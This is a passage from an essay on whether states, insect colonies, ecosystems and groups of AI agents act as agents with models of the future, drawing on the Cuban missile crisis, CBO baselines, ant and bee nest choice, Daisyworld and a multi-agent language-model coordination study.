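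Routines also help explain why Kennedy gave up the air strike. He wanted a small attack on the missiles alone, but Air Force planners started from an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba, and added airports, storage depots and artillery near the American base at Guantánamo. Their manuals classified the missiles as "mobile", so they assumed they would have to bomb a wide area. It later turned out that crews would need six days to move a missile and reassemble it. Allison concludes that the Air Force was wrong to say that a small strike couldn't be relied on. But according to Raymond Garthoff, who worked on the crisis at the State Department, American photographs showed only 33 of the 42 medium-range missiles, so the planners may have been right that a small strike was unreliable, though not for the reason they gave.

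Soviet crews built the sites to the layout they used at home and at first did little to hide them. We would expect this from crews following their usual instructions, but it is hard to explain if we think of the Soviet Union as one actor trying to keep a secret.

Allison sometimes stretches the evidence for routines. He argues that the Navy ignored an order from Kennedy to move the blockade closer to Cuba. He infers this mainly from where a destroyer boarded one freighter and from signs that a tanker had slipped through earlier. Later researchers, including Dan Caldwell, who studied naval records, disputed that the Navy had defied the president.

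On 19 September, the chiefs of the US intelligence agencies unanimously approved an estimate that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. The director of the CIA, John McCone, suspected that it would, but he was on his honeymoon on the Riviera, and his deputy was reluctant to pass on his telegrams. So the government had an official expectation that one of its most senior intelligence officials rejected, but this expectation did little to guide its actions. The committee that planned spy flights had already decided on 10 September to avoid western Cuba because it feared losing a plane. When the committee reversed that decision in October, it in effect abandoned the estimate without formally reconsidering it.

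Both states had thousands of people working to predict the other's behaviour, but at the point that mattered most neither had a model of the future to act on. According to The New York Review of Books, Khrushchev had no plan for what to do if the Americans discovered the missiles early. Kennedy's advisers hadn't considered what they would do if Khrushchev ignored their warnings. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, later called this "a failure of foresight".

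### Bargaining

The advisers who met Kennedy on 16 October saw different problems. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought the missiles made little military difference, because it hardly mattered whether a missile that killed you came from Cuba or the Soviet Union. The Joint Chiefs of Staff saw a chance to get rid of Fidel Castro. Robert Kennedy didn't want his brother to order a surprise attack like the one on Pearl Harbor. The president had publicly promised to act if offensive missiles appeared, and congressional elections were three weeks away.

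In this account, the air strike lost because McNamara, Robert Kennedy and the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen united against it. The president trusted these three men most, and the strike's supporters included people he trusted less. Robert Kennedy later said that the world might have been blown up if any of six of the fourteen people involved had been president. The United States Institute of Peace also says the outcome could have been very different under another president.

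Bargaining explains why the blockade beat the air strike, which the other two accounts only partly explain. It doesn't explain why every serious option involved removing the missiles, because the officials agreed on that once McNamara dropped his objection. The same evidence can also support different accounts. Bernstein's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* opens with Kennedy telling his advisers that he should have said "we don't care" a month earlier, but that doing nothing after his warning would increase the risks. This could be a state protecting its credibility or a politician constrained by his own speeches.

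Allison thought that "where you stand depends on where you sit," meaning that one could often predict an official's position from his job. If so, much of the bargaining depends on the officials' posts rather than on who holds them. But few people would have predicted from McNamara's job that he would be the one to play down the missiles. The political scientist Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that the president chooses most of his senior officials and decides which of them to listen to. Kennedy picked the people in the room, so a coalition of his closest advisers may only have told him what he was inclined to hear.

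Other scholars have doubted that the accounts are precise enough to compare. Bendor and Hammond (1992) examined the logic of all three in *Rethinking Allison's Models* and concluded that they need substantial reformulation. Allison and Philip Zelikow revised the book in 1999. Bernstein argues in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the new edition still doesn't explain the crisis and keeps some of the old conceptual problems.

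### Persons and positions

Most scholars of international relations would probably say that a state is only a useful fiction. In *The state as person in international theory*, the political scientist Wendt (2004) argues that states are persons in a real but limited sense. He says they have desires, beliefs about their surroundings and lasting identities, and choose what to do based on these. In his view, it would be a miracle for theories that treat states this way to work so well without referring to something real.

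Wendt gives several reasons why a state's intentions can't be reduced to those of its members. People may carry out a policy that none of them wants, because they are following orders or a voting rule. When we list the intentions of citizens, we have to mention the state, because without it they wouldn't be citizens. And a state can keep an intention after all its members have been replaced. He also thinks it "arguably decisive" that groups can do things no individual can, such as fight a war. This last reason seems to me the weakest, because no violinist can perform a quartet alone either, yet we can explain the performance by what each of the four players does.

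Wendt's appeal to distributed cognition, meaning thought spread over several people and their tools, is more persuasive. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied how the crew of a US Navy ship navigates. Some sailors take bearings on landmarks, another records them, and another plots them on a chart to find the ship's position. Wendt argues that a state similarly knows how to fight a war, although no individual knows how to do all the tasks involved. Such a system can easily fail. In the Cuban case, the agent's sighting, the refugees' reports and the shipping records were in different offices in September, and nobody put them together in time for the estimate.

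The argument from miracles is less convincing, because the theories' success has another explanation. If almost any American president would have objected to Soviet missiles near Florida, then "the United States wants them gone" will predict well even if it only summarises what presidents want. Analysts also often decide what a state's goals were after they know what it did. *Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics* (2005), a reply to Wendt, doubts that any state is in practice the perfect corporate agent he describes.

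Colin Wight, another international relations theorist, accepts that a state is real and is more than its members, but argues that only people who hold positions in it exercise its agency. Kennedy could order a blockade because he was president, but the decision was his. This view fits the blockade very well but the September estimate less well, since the official view was a text that several agencies had agreed on, and it stayed official after some of the people responsible for acting on it had stopped believing it. Wight could reply that the text had no effect until somebody used it.

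A few philosophers and political scientists also ask whether states are conscious. In 2015 Eric Schwitzgebel argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious, because it has the features materialists usually look for in a conscious being, such as extensive internal communication and flexible responses to its surroundings. Adam Lerner argued in 2021 that scholars of international relations have been too quick to dismiss the possibility. Wendt, by contrast, thinks states can't be conscious if materialism is true. This debate doesn't affect whether states are agents, since agency doesn't require consciousness.

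### A forecast that binds Congress

Official forecasts that guide a state's actions are easier to find in budgeting than in diplomacy. Congress set up the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974 so that it would not have to depend on the president's figures. CBO regularly projects federal revenue, spending and deficits for the next ten years, assuming that current laws generally stay the same. Its analysts don't expect the laws to stay the same, but the assumption gives Congress a baseline to compare each bill with.

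If the baseline shows revenue of $5,000 billion in some future year, and CBO expects $4,900 billion under a tax bill, the bill costs $100 billion that year. Costs matter because of the Senate's rules. Most major bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate, but certain budget bills can pass with a simple majority. Senators can object to any part of such a bill that would increase deficits after the period the budget covers, usually ten years, and overruling them takes 60 votes. This is the main reason Republicans wrote expiry dates into the tax cuts of 2001 and many of those of 2017.

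The baseline does well on the four tests for a group's own model of the future. It carries information about later years, it combines the work of specialists on many programmes, it isn't a copy of anyone's personal forecast, and Congress acts on it. Something close to an experiment in 2025 showed what happens when someone changes it. Senate Republicans wanted to make the expiring tax cuts permanent. Measured against the usual baseline, their bill would add about $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. They instead used a baseline that assumed the existing cuts would continue, so extending them appeared to cost nothing and the permanent cuts could pass with a simple majority.

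Nobody had changed their mind about the economy, but the new baseline changed what the Senate could do. The senators already knew which law they wanted, and they adopted the baseline as the group's official view to get it, like the director who votes against a premise to block a plant. An analyst who treated Congress as a single agent would get the order of events backwards, concluding that it had revised its expectations and then found the tax cuts affordable.

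CBO regularly publishes evaluations of its accuracy. In January 2001 it projected surpluses totalling $5.6 trillion for 2002 to 2011, but the government ran deficits totalling about $6.1 trillion. CBO later attributed most of the difference to new laws, which the baseline deliberately leaves out, and the rest to errors about the economy and other matters. Even after CBO allows for new laws, its revenue projections have typically missed by roughly 5% for the coming fiscal year and by about twice as much for five years later. The largest errors tend to come when it fails to foresee a recession, and other forecasters usually miss those recessions too. The baseline is still a model of the future despite these errors.

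It is less clear whether the baseline belongs to the United States as a whole or only to Congress. The White House budget office makes its own projections, often assuming that Congress will pass the president's proposals. The Federal Reserve makes separate forecasts when it sets interest rates. Like the chair company, the American government acts on several models of the future at once.

### When leaders die

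Robert Kennedy's remark about the six men who might have blown up the world suggests that a state's behaviour depends heavily on who leads it. We can't rerun 1962 with another president, and ordinary changes of leader are poor evidence of how much leaders matter. Voters and generals often remove leaders because the economy is doing badly, so a recovery under the next leader might have happened anyway.

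To get around this, the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), studied leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of such deaths usually has little to do with the economy. They found 57 such deaths since the Second World War with enough data, and compared each country's average growth in the five years before the death with the five years after.

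Jones and Olken tested whether growth changed by more than it usually does from one period to the next when a new leader took over, and found that it did. They looked at changes in either direction because a new leader may be better or worse than the old one. If growth rises from 2% to 5% in one country and falls from 5% to 2% in another, the average change is zero, but both economies have changed a lot. Jones and Olken estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average, which means better than about five leaders in six, raises annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points.

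The effect came from autocracies. In Mozambique, for example, the economy had been shrinking under Samora Machel, who ran a one-party state and died in a plane crash in 1986. It grew under his successor, who moved away from central planning. The effect was strongest where no parties or legislature limited the leader's power, and Jones and Olken found no detectable effect in democracies.

Growth is an indirect measure of what a state does, since it can change when a government pursues the same aims more competently. The result for democracies also doesn't prove that their leaders are unimportant. When a democratic leader dies, the successor often comes from the same party and keeps many of the same ministers, so the two leaders may differ little. The evidence on managers who changed firms has a similar weakness, because boards choose managers whose plans they like.

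Still, the difference between autocracies and democracies is a problem for the view that a state is more of an agent the more consistently it acts like one. An autocracy with an unchallenged ruler may be very consistent, and a one-agent model could fit it perfectly, as it would have fitted the simulated countries if the same citizen had always decided. But the agent would be the ruler, and the pattern may end when the ruler dies. In a democracy, more of the pattern seems to survive a change of leader, but agencies, parties and courts often pursue conflicting aims.

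### Which predictions to trust

The single-actor account works best when nearly everyone who might make the decision would choose the same thing. American officials disagreed about how to get the missiles out of Cuba, but after the first day hardly any of them argued for leaving them there. An analyst who didn't know which officials were involved could still have predicted that the United States would try to get the missiles removed.

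Treating a state as an agent works less well when an action depends on an organisation whose interests differ from the leaders'. In the mid-1950s, analysts who asked what weapons would best serve the Soviet Union predicted that it would soon build a large fleet of long-range bombers. It didn't, and Allison thinks one reason was that the air force was weak within the Soviet military. Someone who knew this, and that the other services would fight to keep their budgets, would have predicted more cautiously.

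The account can also be right about what a state will do but badly wrong about when. States rarely surrender while they are winning, so their costs and prospects do matter. But in the five cases Allison had examined, every state fought on for some time after the costs of continuing came to exceed the benefits. He thought this was because people who have staked their careers on a war rarely conclude that it was a mistake, so peace usually comes only after their opponents in the government gain power. In 1968 he applied this to North Vietnam and predicted that it would surrender only after a change of leaders in Hanoi. North Vietnam never surrendered. The United States withdrew its troops in 1973, under a different president from the one who had sent most of them.

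## Do insect colonies and ecosystems look ahead?

Biologists can give an ant colony a choice between nests, and then give the same choice to one worker on her own. This lets them compare the group's decision with a member's, whereas nobody can rerun the Cuban missile crisis to see what Kennedy would have done without his advisers.

Researchers favour ants of the genus *Temnothorax*. Some species live in acorns and hollow twigs, in colonies of fewer than a hundred workers. These homes fall apart easily, so the ants move often. About a quarter of the workers search for new sites, and they prefer dark cavities with narrow entrances. A scout that accepts a cavity leads another ant to it, and that ant may then recruit others.

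### Decoys and long lists

Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes an experiment in which 26 colonies chose between a dark nest with a wide entrance and a bright nest with a narrow one. Adding a third nest, as dark as the first but with an even wider entrance, shouldn't affect the preference between the original two, because the third nest is worse than the first. Yet honeybees and hummingbirds change their preference between two kinds of nectar when someone adds an inferior third.

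In *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt (2011) tested whether decoy nests changed how ants chose between two other nests. Single ants changed their preference depending on which decoy they had met, while whole colonies kept the same preference with or without a decoy.

In a second experiment, described in *Groups have a larger cognitive capacity than individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt (2012) varied the number of nests from two to eight, half of them good and half poor. Lone ants chose worse when there were more nests, while colonies did equally well with two or eight. An ant in a colony visits only a few of the sites, whereas a lone ant visits many before choosing. *Rational time investment during collective decision making in Temnothorax ants* reports that lone ants, unlike colonies, also make the error of spending longer on a choice between two similar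 nests than between two less similar ones, although a mistake between similar nests matters less.

Colonies don't always choose better, though. Yong (2013), in *Madness of Crowds*, reports that single ants beat colonies when the difference between two nests was easy to detect. Colonies depend on recruits bringing in more recruits, and Sasaki, in *Psychology of a superorganism*, warns that this feedback can lock a group into a poor choice. In the mathematical model in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, the best strength of feedback depends on the number of options, so a group that is well adjusted for two options may look irrational when it has three.

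### Choosing without comparing

An ant colony will reject a mediocre nest if there is a good one nearby, but accept the same nest if the alternative is worse. Pratt (2005), in *Behavioral mechanisms of collective nest-site choice by the ant Temnothorax curvispinosus*, traces this to a delay in recruitment, which doesn't require any ant to compare the two sites. A scout waits longer before recruiting others to a poor site, so the better site gains ants sooner.

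*A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* (Robinson, Franks and colleagues, 2011) argues that the ants may need even less than this. If ten scouts have minimum standards running from 1 to 10, a nest of quality 7 satisfies seven of them and a nest of quality 4 satisfies four. A scout that rejects one nest keeps searching and may find the other. The colony chooses the better nest, even though each ant only accepts or rejects the nest she is visiting. A decoy of quality 3 would satisfy three scouts, but it wouldn't change how any scout judges the other two nests. *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality* (Yamamoto and Hasegawa, 2017) reports that workers of another ant, *Myrmica kotokui*, do vary in their thresholds in this way.

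A colony can have more consistent preferences than an ant that has to choose alone. This is good evidence that the colony behaves like a single decision-maker, but its members' thresholds and the way they recruit one another explain the consistency. A lone ant's choices are a poor guide to the colony's because isolation forces her to do a job she doesn't normally do.

### Bees that stop one another

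A honeybee colony reproduces in spring, when several thousand workers leave the hive with their mother queen. They cluster nearby while a few hundred of the oldest bees look for a home. A scout that likes a site returns and performs a waggle dance, which shows other bees where the site is. Scouts dance more intensely for better sites. According to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study*, most of the bees never visit any site and most of the scouts visit only one, but swarms consistently agree on the best one available.

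Seeley et al. (2011) took two swarms, one at a time, to an island without natural nesting cavities and offered each swarm two identical boxes. They marked scouts with pink or yellow paint according to which box they had visited, and recorded stop signals, brief vibrations that one bee gives while butting another with her head. After enough of these signals, a dancing scout stops dancing and soon stops visiting her site. While the swarms were still choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts that had visited the other box and 24 from scouts that had visited their own. Once a swarm had chosen, its scouts sent stop signals to dancers for both boxes, which probably helps gather all the scouts before the swarm takes off.

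Because scouts aim their stop signals at rivals, the signals can widen the leading box's advantage. Suppose 30 scouts favour box A and 20 favour box B. Every meeting between rivals involves one bee from each side, so both sides lose about the same number to stop signals, say six. That leaves 24 and 14. If the twelve bees that gave up now follow the remaining dancers in proportion to their numbers, the totals become about 31.6 and 18.4, and A's lead grows from 10 to about 13.

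If scouts instead stopped every dancer they met, each side might lose a fifth of its bees, leaving 24 and 16. The ten freed bees would split in the same proportion, restoring the totals to 30 and 20. Meanwhile, other scouts would keep discovering the two boxes at equal rates, pulling the totals closer together. The models of Seeley et al. therefore predict a permanent deadlock between equal sites if the signals are indiscriminate or too rare. A deadlocked swarm might never take off, or might have trouble staying together in the air. If scouts send enough signals to dancers for the rival site, the swarm picks one of the two sites at random.

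Neuroscientists use similar models to describe how the brain makes choices, with groups of neurons gathering evidence for different options and inhibiting one another. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* treats the whole swarm as one organism and predicts that, like a person, it will decide more slowly when it has more options and faster when the options are better. This likeness supports the view that a swarm makes decisions as a unit. But the models describe choosing between options, not predicting the future. The number of scouts at each box reflects how good the box seems now. That number carries some information about the future, because a cavity that is dry in May will probably be dry in January, but only in the loose sense that a thermostat's reading does too.

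Selection can explain why bees store honey for winter, although the habit looks like foresight and most of the workers who gather the honey die before then. Colonies that stored too little died and left no swarms. The workers only need to keep filling the combs while there is nectar outside and room inside.

### Ants and worsening nests

Showing that a colony looks ahead requires two nests that are identical now but likely to differ later. Tyler, Vassie and Sasaki (2024), in *Does the history of option quality affect nest site choice*, came close to this design. They let 30 colonies of acorn ants explore two nests for several days while the ants' home was intact. One nest started very bright and became darker each day, and the other started dark and became brighter. On the fifth day both had the same light level. The experimenters then took the roof off the ants' home.

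In a control test, the light in each nest stayed constant until the two were made equal. Colonies then preferred the nest that had been darker, by 18 to 6 going by the reported statistics. The nests no longer differed, so the colonies were using memory. When the light had been changing, slightly more colonies chose the improving nest, although it had been the brighter of the two on every earlier day. That preference could have been chance, but it differed significantly from the one in the control test. In a follow-up, the improving nest became the better of the two by the third day, and colonies chose it by about 18 to 7.

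A colony that expected trends to continue would behave this way. But Tyler and colleagues concede that the ants may have remembered only the fourth day. On that day, the two nests were almost equal in the first experiment, and the improving nest was much darker in the follow-up. Even a real preference for improvement could be a fixed response to a cue, like the council contractor's rule about salt lorries. A better test would be to keep colonies where improving nests regularly collapse a day later. If the colonies learned to choose the worsening nest, they would be responding to what the trend predicts.

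The expectation might also belong to individual ants. The observers found only about one scout in the target nests at each daily count, and *Temnothorax* workers can remember nest sites for at least six days. If one well-travelled scout noticed the trend and the others followed her, the colony would resemble the company that follows its head of planning. Tyler and colleagues also consider whether scouts leave chemical footprints that later visitors read. Such footprints would store the record in the nest instead of in any ant's memory, but the data don't clearly support this hypothesis.

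### Organism or coincidence

Ecologists have argued for a century about whether a forest is a unit. In 1916 the American botanist Frederic Clements described plant communities as organisms that are born, grow, mature and die. When a farmer abandons a field in the south-eastern United States, weeds and grasses come first, then pines, and finally oaks and hickories. Clements saw this succession as the community developing towards an adult form that the climate determines.

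In 1926 Henry Gleason replied that a plant community is little more than a coincidence. Each species grows wherever its seeds arrive and conditions suit it, so species with similar needs turn up together. Pines reach the field early and grow fast, but their seedlings do badly in shade, which young oaks tolerate. An oak forest can therefore replace the pines without anything in the field representing that forest in advance.

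Later evidence mostly favoured Gleason. In the 1950s Robert Whittaker counted trees at different elevations in the Great Smoky Mountains and found that species appeared and disappeared at different points on the slopes rather than in groups. Pollen in lake sediments shows that North American trees moved north at different speeds after the last ice age, and some formed combinations that no longer exist. If the community were an organism, its species should have moved together.

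Relations between species can still be important under Gleason's view. Bali and Lombok have distinct sets of birds, although the strait between them is narrow enough for birds to cross. Some ecologists suspect that the species on each island have adapted to one another so closely that outside species can't establish themselves.

### Daisyworld

In the 1970s James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis proposed that living things help keep the Earth habitable, an idea they called the Gaia hypothesis. Critics asked how organisms could manage this without foresight or planning. In 1983 Andrew Watson and Lovelock answered with Daisyworld, a simulated planet with grey soil, a slowly brightening sun, and black and white daisies.

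Both kinds of daisy grow best at 22.5°C and not at all below 5°C or above 40°C:

growth = free ground × [1 − 0.003265 × (22.5 − local temperature)²]

They also die at the same constant rate. Black daisies absorb sunlight, so in the standard version a black patch is 10°C warmer than a white one. Regulation then works as follows:

1. The two populations can both hold steady only if they grow equally fast. This happens when the black patches are 5°C too warm, at 27.5°C, and the white ones 5°C too cool, at 17.5°C.
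2. If the sun brightens and warms every patch by a degree, the black daisies move further from their ideal temperature and the white ones move closer to it.
3. White daisies therefore spread at the expense of black ones, and the planet reflects more light.
4. The planet cools until the patches are back at 27.5°C and 17.5°C.

Solving the model's equations for three strengths of sunlight gives these figures:

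| Sunlight | Temperature without daisies | Temperature with daisies | Black daisies | White daisies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10°C | 25°C | 55% of ground | 12% of ground |
| 100% | 27°C | 22°C | 27% | 40% |
| 120% | 41°C | 20°C | 10% | 58% |

Daisyworld gets slightly cooler as its sun gets stronger, because white daisies cover more of it. Once the sun becomes too strong for even the white daisies, they die and the temperature jumps. But the planet has no model of the future. If two Daisyworlds had the same sunlight and daisies today, and one sun was about to flare, the planets would behave identically until it did.

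### What an ecosystem can store

Daisyworld responds only to present conditions. Power, Watson and colleagues (2015), in *What can ecosystems learn?*, argue that an ecosystem can also store several past conditions, much as a neural network stores patterns. (This Watson is Richard, a computer scientist.) In the simplest rule for training such a network, which goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb, the connection between two units changes in proportion to the product of their activity:

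change in connection = learning rate × activity of unit i × activity of unit j

Units that are often active together come to activate one another. The network can later complete a whole pattern from part of it.

Power and colleagues derive the same rule for competing species. A mutation that reduces the harm a plant of species i suffers from species j helps more where j is common. Species i also produces more such mutations when it is common itself. So if two species each have a density of 10 in wet years and a third has a density of 1, the first two adapt to each other ten times as fast as either adapts to the third. They also assume that no species can escape competition altogether. If a species competes less with some neighbours, it must compete more with others.

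One simulation put 400 species in two alternating climates, each of which favoured a different set. After several hundred rounds of evolution, it removed the climatic differences and restarted the community from random mixtures of species. The community settled into one of the two compositions the climates had favoured. A few species from one composition were enough to bring back the rest, and a blend of the two turned into whichever it resembled more. When the climate changed gradually from one to the other, the community kept its old composition well past the midpoint and then switched abruptly.

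The memory didn't last. Two stable states appeared after about 525 generations, but one soon took over, and after about 575 it was also breaking down. The simulation included only competition, and rival species harmed each other equally. One of the paper's reviewers, Rob Knight, pointed out that microbes often have one-sided relations, as when one species makes an antibiotic and the other has no defense against it. Power and colleagues reply that their learning rule doesn't require equal relations, although the simulated results rely on them.

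They also propose a laboratory test. Researchers would keep a community of microbes in altered conditions for many generations, then restore the original conditions and look for a new stable state. They could then add the evolved strains to the original community one at a time to find out whether the memory lies in single species or in the relations between them. Simpler kinds of memory occur in the wild. Terry Hughes and colleagues found in 2019 that corals on the Great Barrier Reef bleached less in the hot summer of 2017 than they would have under the same heat in 2016. The most vulnerable corals had died, and the survivors may have become hardier. The reef kept a trace of one event, whereas the simulated community stored two separate patterns.

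Even the simulated memory is a poor candidate for a model of the future. It records old climates, so it is a guide to the future only if those climates return. When Power and colleagues switched a community that had evolved in one climate to the other, its composition stayed much the same. The community also does not use the record to choose between actions according to their results.

### Planets without offspring

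In 1981 the biochemist W. Ford Doolittle raised what is probably the best-known objection to Gaia. Mammals control their temperature well because those with better control left more offspring. The Earth has no offspring and doesn't compete with other Earths, so natural selection can't have shaped it in the same way. If cooling the planet made one kind of alga reproduce more slowly, a rival that enjoyed the cooler climate without helping to produce it would replace that alga.

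Daisyworld answers part of this objection, because a white daisy cools the planet by cooling itself and gives up nothing extra to do so. But this works only when what is good for the daisy also steadies the planet's temperature. In 1998 David Robertson and Joe Robinson let the daisies evolve to grow best at whatever temperature they experienced, and the regulation disappeared.

Ecosystems can have something like offspring if people help. In 2000 William Swenson, David Sloan Wilson and Roberta Elias grew plants in pots of soil, used soil from the pots with the largest plants to start a new set, and repeated this for many rounds. Selection among these small ecosystems changed how well the plants grew. Forests don't normally reproduce this way, but honeybee colonies do whenever they swarm.

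Doolittle later revised his view, arguing in 2014 that selection could also work through survival alone, since systems that happen to be stable outlast the rest, much as some firms outlast others. In 2018 he and Andrew Inkpen suggested that selection can favour patterns of interaction, which they compared to a song that different singers perform. In the nitrogen cycle, some microbes turn nitrogen gas into ammonia, others turn ammonia into nitrate, and others turn nitrate back into gas. Each step produces a substance that organisms able to carry out the next step can live on. New species therefore keep taking up these steps, whatever happens to particular species.

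Selection through survival explains why some patterns last, but the evidence from the Earth is weak because we have only one planet to study, and nobody would be here to study it if it had become uninhabitable. This kind of selection also has little power to build a complicated mechanism step by step, because there are no descendants to inherit each improvement.

### Colonies, cycles and the three claims

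The nitrogen cycle is a good example of a pattern that survives a change of members, perhaps a better one than any company, though a particular forest is a poor example if Gleason was right. Honeybee workers live for about six weeks in summer, but their colony can last for years and raise a new queen when the old one fails. Many *Temnothorax* colonies have only one queen and die out some time after she does, so they depend on one member much as a small firm depends on its owner.

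Neither insect colonies nor ecosystems clearly model the future, though colonies come closer. The number of scout bees committed to each site guides where a swarm goes, changing it would change the destination, and it isn't a copy of any one bee's opinion. But nobody has shown that this number carries information about the future, except in the sense that good sites tend to stay good. Stapleton and Froese think that insect colonies may be the clearest example of collective agency, because the workers are agents themselves but also serve the needs of the colony. However, a colony can meet that standard without forecasting anything.

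Treating a colony as an agent helps more with predicting what it will choose than with explaining how it chooses. Someone who knows how good two nests are can usually predict which one a colony will choose without knowing which scouts found them. But to predict when the colony will make a mistake, they need to know how the ants recruit one another. For example, a colony may stay in a mediocre nest if early recruits have already filled it when a scout finds a better one.

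## Do groups of AI systems form agents of their own?

Groups of AI systems are easier to study than ant colonies because a researcher can run the same group two hundred times, change one sentence in its instructions, and read the reasoning each member wrote before it acted. The members are usually large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each acts on its own instructions and its own record of what has happened so far.

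### Capabilities and goals that no member has

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Lewis Hammond and many co-authors, includes emergent agency among the dangers of running many AI agents together. The concern is that a group may have capabilities or goals that none of its members has alone. A termite colony, for example, can build a mound that no single termite could. It might also be unreasonable to say that a single termite wants a mound, but we can predict the colony's behaviour well by treating the mound as its goal. The report follows Dennett in ascribing goals wherever doing so helps with prediction.

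It is easier to believe that a group of AI systems has capabilities its members lack than that the group is an agent. Several narrow programs that plan research, predict the properties of molecules and synthesise chemicals could together design compounds that none of them could design alone. The actor and critic are another example, since they pursued reward together but neither did so on its own. But a group can have such a capability without being an agent. A production line has no goals, even though its workers can together make a car that none of them could make alone.

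The report's example of emergent goals is a group of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only tries to increase engagement or filter out unwelcome posts, but together they steadily shift the users' politics. Predicting the group's behaviour well wouldn't be enough to show that it wants this shift. Suppose posts from one party happen to get more replies, so the bots promote them. Anyone who describes the group as partisan will predict its behaviour correctly until the other party's posts start to get more replies. A partisan agent would then keep promoting the first party, but these bots would switch to the other one because they promote posts only to increase engagement.

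The report describes its discussion of emergent agency as speculative. It mentions simple robots, modelled on termites, that build structures without central control, but it identifies no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents. This discussion is the only part of the report without a case study.

### Companies without people

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a company is already a special case of artificial intelligence. His definition of an agent is much like Pettit's, and he thinks robots can meet it with electronic hardware and companies with "social" hardware. Unlike Dennett, List treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence that something is an agent, not as what makes it one.

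List adds that acting together isn't enough to make a group an agent. When workers strike, or villagers cooperate to provide something they all need, only the individuals are agents. This warning is useful for AI systems because a thousand programs working on the same task can look like a single agent when they are more like the striking workers.

List also compares how companies and AI systems depend on people. Given a company's procedures, its attitudes supervene on (are fixed by) its members' attitudes. An AI system's designers help to cause its attitudes, but their own attitudes don't fix them. The attitudes of a group of AI agents would be fixed by those of its member machines, so someone could know everything the designers wanted and still be unable to say what the group would do. For List, this raises a problem of responsibility. After a ferry sank in the English Channel in 1987 and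 killed almost two hundred people, an inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the harm. He thinks the company itself should have been held responsible, and that some AI systems might one day have to be held responsible for what they do.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect that AI agents with human-level abilities could form group agents, such as fully automated corporations, whose representations and motives might differ from their members'. Such a corporation would need fewer layers of management because an AI chief executive could talk to every employee. Its members might be copies of one agent.

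If the copies also shared a goal, they would avoid two obstacles to group agency in human firms. The regional managers of the chair company reported low forecasts to protect their bonuses, and Moen's directors voted against what they believed in order to block a plant. Copies that wanted the same thing would have no reason to do either. However, such a corporation might be coherent because, like an autocracy, it is really one agent acting through many members. The two departments that stayed with the old software also showed that a shared goal isn't enough for coherence. Genewein and colleagues describe a possible future, and they say it is an open question how much a group of similar language models can achieve through synergy.

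### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tried to measure synergy, meaning information that several members carry jointly and none carries alone. He gave ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a guessing game. Each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate or see one another's guesses, and they don't know how many others there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

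The obvious strategy, searching by halving the range, fails if every agent uses it. Suppose there are ten agents and the target is 137. They guess 25 each, which adds up to 250 and is too high, then 12 each, which is too low. After a few more rounds they are stuck between 13 each, for a total of 130, and 14 each, for 140. To reach 137, seven of them have to guess 14 while three guess 13, so agents that started out the same must come to behave differently.

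Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three sets of instructions:

- Plain: the rules of the game and advice to search by halving the range.
- Persona: the same, plus a short description of a character for each agent, such as a Serbian engineer in Berlin who likes classical music.
- Persona and others: the same again, plus an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

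He then applied three measures of synergy. The first asks whether the group's error in one round predicts its error in the next better than the members' separate guesses do:

score = I(group's error now; group's error next) − sum over members of I(member's guess now; group's error next)

As before, I stands for mutual information in bits. For an example of a positive score, suppose two night watchmen each seem to leave a lamp on or off at random, but their lamps match one night and differ the next. Someone who sees that the lamps match tonight knows that they will differ tomorrow, which is 1 bit of information. Either lamp alone reveals nothing about this, so the score is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. If ten watchmen instead all turn their lamps on one night and off the next, each lamp alone gives the same 1 bit about tomorrow as all ten together, and the score is 1 − 10 = −9. Shared information among members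 therefore lowers the score, which can be negative even when some synergy exists.

The second measure covers pairs of agents. It splits the information that their current guesses give about their next guesses into what each agent provides alone, what both provide, and what only the combination provides. The last part is the pair's synergy, and the group's score is the median synergy over all 45 pairs. The third measures how well three agents' guesses predict the group's next error, and how much the third agent adds to the best pair.

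Small samples can produce apparent synergy by chance, so Riedl compared each group's score with scores from shuffled versions of its record. Shuffling the rounds breaks the connection between what the agents do now and what happens next. A group's score is evidence of coordination only if it is higher than the shuffled scores.

| | Plain | Persona | Persona and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical score on the first measure, after correction | above zero | above zero | above zero |
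| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Do three agents help predict the next error? | no | no | yes |
| Does the third add to the best pair? | slightly | no | no |

The three kinds of group did not differ significantly in how often they won.

### Six hundred weak results

On the first measure, about 3.5% of the 600 groups (about 21) had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 30 or so expected by chance. Yet when Riedl pooled the 600 p-values, he got a result that chance would produce less than once in 10¹⁶ times.

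The two figures are compatible, because the pooled test adds up evidence that is too weak to count in any single group. It uses the sum

−2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p₆₀₀)

If only chance were at work, the p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the sum would be about 1,200, give or take 49. If instead every group had a p-value of 0.2, no group would be significant by itself, but the sum would be about 1,931, far more than chance would plausibly produce. Many groups may therefore have leaned slightly towards synergy without any of them showing it clearly.

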